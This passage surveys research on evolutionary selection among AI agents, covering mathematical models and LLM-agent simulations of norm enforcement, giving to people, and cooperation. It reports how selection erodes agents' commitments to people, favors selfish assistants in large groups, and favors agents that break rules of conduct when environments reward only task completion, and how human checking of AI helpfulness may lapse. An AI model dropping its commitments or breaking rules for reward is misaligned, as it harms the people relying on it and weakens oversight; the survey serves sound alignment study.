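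This rule works much like Tennenholtz's program. It also blocks the secret handshake, because residents judge a newcomer by its constitution rather than its behavior. The population can therefore keep giving away half its output even though all its members would grow faster if they stopped.

### What repeated mutation does

Stability of this kind means only that the population can recover from one small group of newcomers. If new types keep appearing in a finite population, selfish agents may by chance grow to a third of the population, enough to give them the advantage. Norm enforcers have a harder task in a selfish population because they need two-thirds.

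Chassang calculates the long-run result for a population of N farms in which one farm changes hands at a time and mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions. Enforcers give away a share s of their beer. The chance that a single mutant's descendants take over is

- (2 − s)^−(N−1) for a selfish agent among norm enforcers
- [(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N−1) for a norm enforcer among selfish agents

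With ten farms and s = 0.5, these chances are about 1 in 38 and 1 in 20,000. The population therefore switches to selfishness far more easily than it switches back. In the long run, the share of norm enforcers is

(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

or about 0.2 percent in this example.

The formula doesn't show how soon enforcement collapses. With 100 farms, the long-run share is practically zero, but a lone selfish mutant's chance of taking over is also tiny, at about 4 in a billion billion. If mutations were so rare that mutants appeared only one at a time, norm enforcement in a large population could last almost indefinitely. Enforcement is in danger when many agents change their principles at about the same time.

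### Giving only from a position of strength

Norm enforcers do badly when they are a minority because they still give beer away and refuse most partners. Chassang's "pragmatic norm enforcers" do both only when there are enough of them. In one numerical version, they trade with everyone until they make up half the population, then trade only with each other. They start giving beer to people when they reach 85 percent of the population, and give half their beer once they reach 95 percent. The table shows what each type invests per round.

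| Share of pragmatic enforcers | Portion they give to people | Each pragmatic enforcer invests | Each selfish agent invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 25% | 0.675 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.475 | 0.05 |

Selfish agents never have the advantage. Chassang proves that, with thresholds like these and very rare mutations, a population of any size consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. During that time, people receive half the beer.

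However, this result compares pragmatic enforcers with selfish agents that trade with anyone. The enforcers gain their advantage by refusing to trade with outsiders, and giving beer away only reduces it. A rival type could also trade only with its own kind but never give anything to people. Against that rival, the same method implies that a population of 30 farms would spend about 17 percent of its time made up entirely of pragmatic enforcers and 83 percent made up entirely of the rival type. The enforcers would do even worse in larger populations.

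### Farms run by a language model

Chassang also simulated populations of 100 farms for 100 rounds, with OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna making every decision. All the farms in a population began with the same one of four constitutions, and each constitution had ten runs:

- **Altruists** gave at least half their beer to people.
- **Enforcers** did the same and rejected partners that weren't committed to giving at least 40 percent.
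- **Norm enforcers** also rejected partners that weren't selective themselves or didn't demand selectiveness, including a rule like this one, from others.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcers** gave half if their partner was committed to giving and 30 percent otherwise. They applied all the restrictions only if people had received more than 40 percent of the beer in the previous round. Otherwise, they required only that a partner give something.

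Each round, 40 farms changed hands. Each agent also had a 25 percent chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch based on its latest results. All agents then revised their whole constitutions, which could hold at most ten principles. The constitutions were the agents' only memory, and the agents used them partly to record which seeds grew well.

The table shows averages over the ten runs. Chassang's "alignment share" is the percentage of all the beer that went to people.

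| Starting constitution | Alignment share | Beer given to people | Beer invested | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 14,645 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 12,376 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 9,562 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 8,828 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave people a larger share than simple enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers turned down about as many trades as norm enforcers, yet gave people roughly a quarter more beer than either norm or simple enforcers. With ten runs each, that difference is only borderline significant. The four constitutions ranked in the same order when Chassang repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

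Giving declined in all four populations. In the last 20 rounds, the first three populations gave people only about 6 percent of their beer. Pragmatic enforcers gave a larger share than the other enforcers throughout, but their share also fell. Agents' commitments to people usually weakened, acquired conditions or gave way to notes about seeds and growth, rather than turning into pure selfishness at once. Agents were still refusing many trades at the end, so exclusion lasted longer than generosity, as we would expect from the comparison with the rival type.

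The decline may not be due to selection alone. Agents revised their constitutions in every round to make them more useful, and this could have worn away the commitments even if farms had changed hands at random. Chassang doesn't report a comparison with random transfers.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their instructions. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, with instructions rewritten from those of the most profitable agents. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. When it charged for the length of answers, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. In a third version, the researchers replaced agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. That increase wasn't statistically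 significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting instructions can shift a population's behavior without selection.

The ranking of Chassang's constitutions is better evidence than the decline, because all four populations went through the same kind of revision. However, the pragmatic constitution mentions giving to people in three principles and the altruist one in only one, so careless revision was less likely to remove giving from the pragmatic constitution.

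Enforcement also did better than generosity in the mathematical model from *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026). People in the model play the ultimatum game and imitate successful players. The AI agents never change, so selection acts on people's behavior rather than on the agents' preferences. When people strongly preferred to imitate the more successful players, about 58 AI responders that rejected low offers were enough to make offers fair in a population with 100 human responders. AI proposers that always offered half had no effect.

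### Concern for partners and concern for outsiders

In the teamwork game, a rare altruist gained more from its partner's response than it lost through its own extra effort. A farmer that gives beer to people gets no such response. The people don't trade with the farmer or help it expand, so the whole gift is a loss.

Visible altruism, a vengeful temper and a conscience can all benefit an agent more than they harm it, because partners treat the agent differently. The theory's main limit in explaining concern for people is that visibility alone doesn't help that concern spread when the people who benefit can't affect the agent's success. Matching agents with their own kind doesn't help either, because the benefit goes to people, not to other agents with the preference.

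Chassang compares this case with human groups, where punishing selfish members can spread because more cooperative groups do better. AI agents that make each other give to people have no such advantage, because giving slows the whole group's growth. Norm enforcers sustain the gifts only by making them a condition of trade, which would work equally well for a wasteful rule, such as one requiring every member to pour away half its beer.

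People can make it worthwhile for AI agents to help them by responding to what the agents do. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI lineages whose copies can either help people, which somewhat slows their own growth, or use all their resources to replicate. They point out that depending on people isn't enough to make helping worthwhile, because if one lineage's help makes people richer and better able to support AI, every lineage benefits, including those that never helped.

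Selection therefore favors helping only if people reward the helpful copies in particular. When rewards are the only benefit, the condition is

r · B ≥ c

where c is what a copy gives up by helping, B is the reward, and r is how much likelier a helpful copy is to receive it than an unhelpful one. Suppose helping uses up 10 percent of a copy's resources and the reward is worth 15 percent. Then r must be at least two-thirds. If people reward 83 percent of helpful copies, they can mistakenly reward only 17 percent of the others.

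People might also help AI systems recover from failures that hit a whole lineage at once. Suppose such a failure happens in one generation out of 50, helping people takes 10 percent of a copy's resources, as before, and people restore only the copies that helped. If the AI systems can't restore themselves, selection favors lineages in which 20 percent of copies help people. The first failure would wipe out a lineage with no helpful copies.

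This incentive is fragile. If people correctly restore 90 percent of helpful copies but also restore 10 percent of unhelpful ones, the favored share of helpful copies falls to about 8 percent. Below about 86 percent accuracy, it is zero. Even if people judge perfectly, it falls to zero once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

People may also stop checking which systems were helpful. Checking takes effort, and the good behavior it produces benefits everyone, including people who didn't check. Lo and Zhao show that selection among people can then favor those who leave the checking to others.

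### Copying the assistants that pay best

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, study selection by ordinary users. In their simulation, 512 users each have an AI assistant, defined by one of three language models and one of two attitudes, "Collective" or "Selfish". For each combination of model and attitude, the model first described strategies in words and then turned them into programs. The assistants played three games, each for 20 rounds, in groups of 4 or 64:

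- In the public goods game, the group doubles whatever its members contribute and divides the result equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common resource game, heavy use now leaves less for later rounds.

After playing, each user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random. They were more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. A user who switched received a new program of the copied kind. Models and attitudes also occasionally changed at random.

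The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in each of 100 runs. In the payoff columns, 0 percent is the worst possible total and 100 percent is the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
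| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Random changes alone would keep the Collective share near 50 percent, so selection worked against the Collective attitude everywhere except in the common resource game with groups of four. Selection was also fairly weak. A user whose payoff was higher by a tenth of the possible range was copied 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an equal payoff. Willis and colleagues found that the strength of selection affected the results, but larger groups still had a greater risk of poor outcomes.

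The public goods game shows why group size matters. A player that contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of 4, but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64. A small group is also more likely to consist entirely of Collective players, which then do well together.

"Collective" and "Selfish" are rough descriptions of what an assistant should want, so this experiment comes closer to selection on preferences than one that copies finished strategies. But the assistants can't see each other's attitudes, only how many players cooperated in the previous round, and in a group of 64 one player's choice barely changes that number. Under these conditions, the theory also predicts selfish behavior.

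Cooperation does better when two agents meet repeatedly and each can respond directly to the other. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulates selection among language-model agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It finds a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer still to the preference models. Language-model agents live in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers, where they can hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children. An agent's moral type determines whether it cares only about itself, about its kin, about those who share its moral concern, or about everyone. Its children inherit this type without mutation. Agents can see each other's types in some runs and must infer them from behavior in others.

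Over 20 runs in four settings, selfish agents did badly. Those who cared about everyone and those who cared about fellow moral agents had the most stable results. But Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as having children without caring for them, and newborns in the simulation usually need their parents' food to survive. Some of the selfish agents' failure may therefore reflect poor parenting rather than how other agents responded to their selfishness.

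### Selection that acts only on what agents do

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an AI agent that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce. A lineage inherits how often its copies choose each action, but it does not inherit motives.

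Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in the rest. A lineage in which every copy completes the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 percent of its copies complete the task and 20 percent follow the rule. If each successful copy makes two new ones, this lineage grows by about 21 percent per generation on average. A single copy in it is rewarded only 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it always completed the task.

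Some of these copies follow the rule, but that doesn't mean they value it. Brennan and colleagues make the same point about a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. Selection there favors agents that always complete the task, whatever objectives their designers gave them.

Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns from the rewards it has seen. Suppose people have rewarded the rule 100 times in some situation, and the agent then moves to a test environment that always rewards the task. The agent needs 100 rewards there before it breaks the rule at least half the time. But an evaluator who checks one decision after each reward will more likely than not see a first violation within 12 checks.

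In small neural networks, this resistance depended heavily on memory. Brennan and colleagues trained them on about 139 examples of what people reward in each situation, then on rewards for completing the task alone. A network that kept training on all its past examples broke the rule 12 percent of the time after 21 new rewards per situation. Similar networks that learned only from the newest example broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four. These networks changed through training, without selection among copies.
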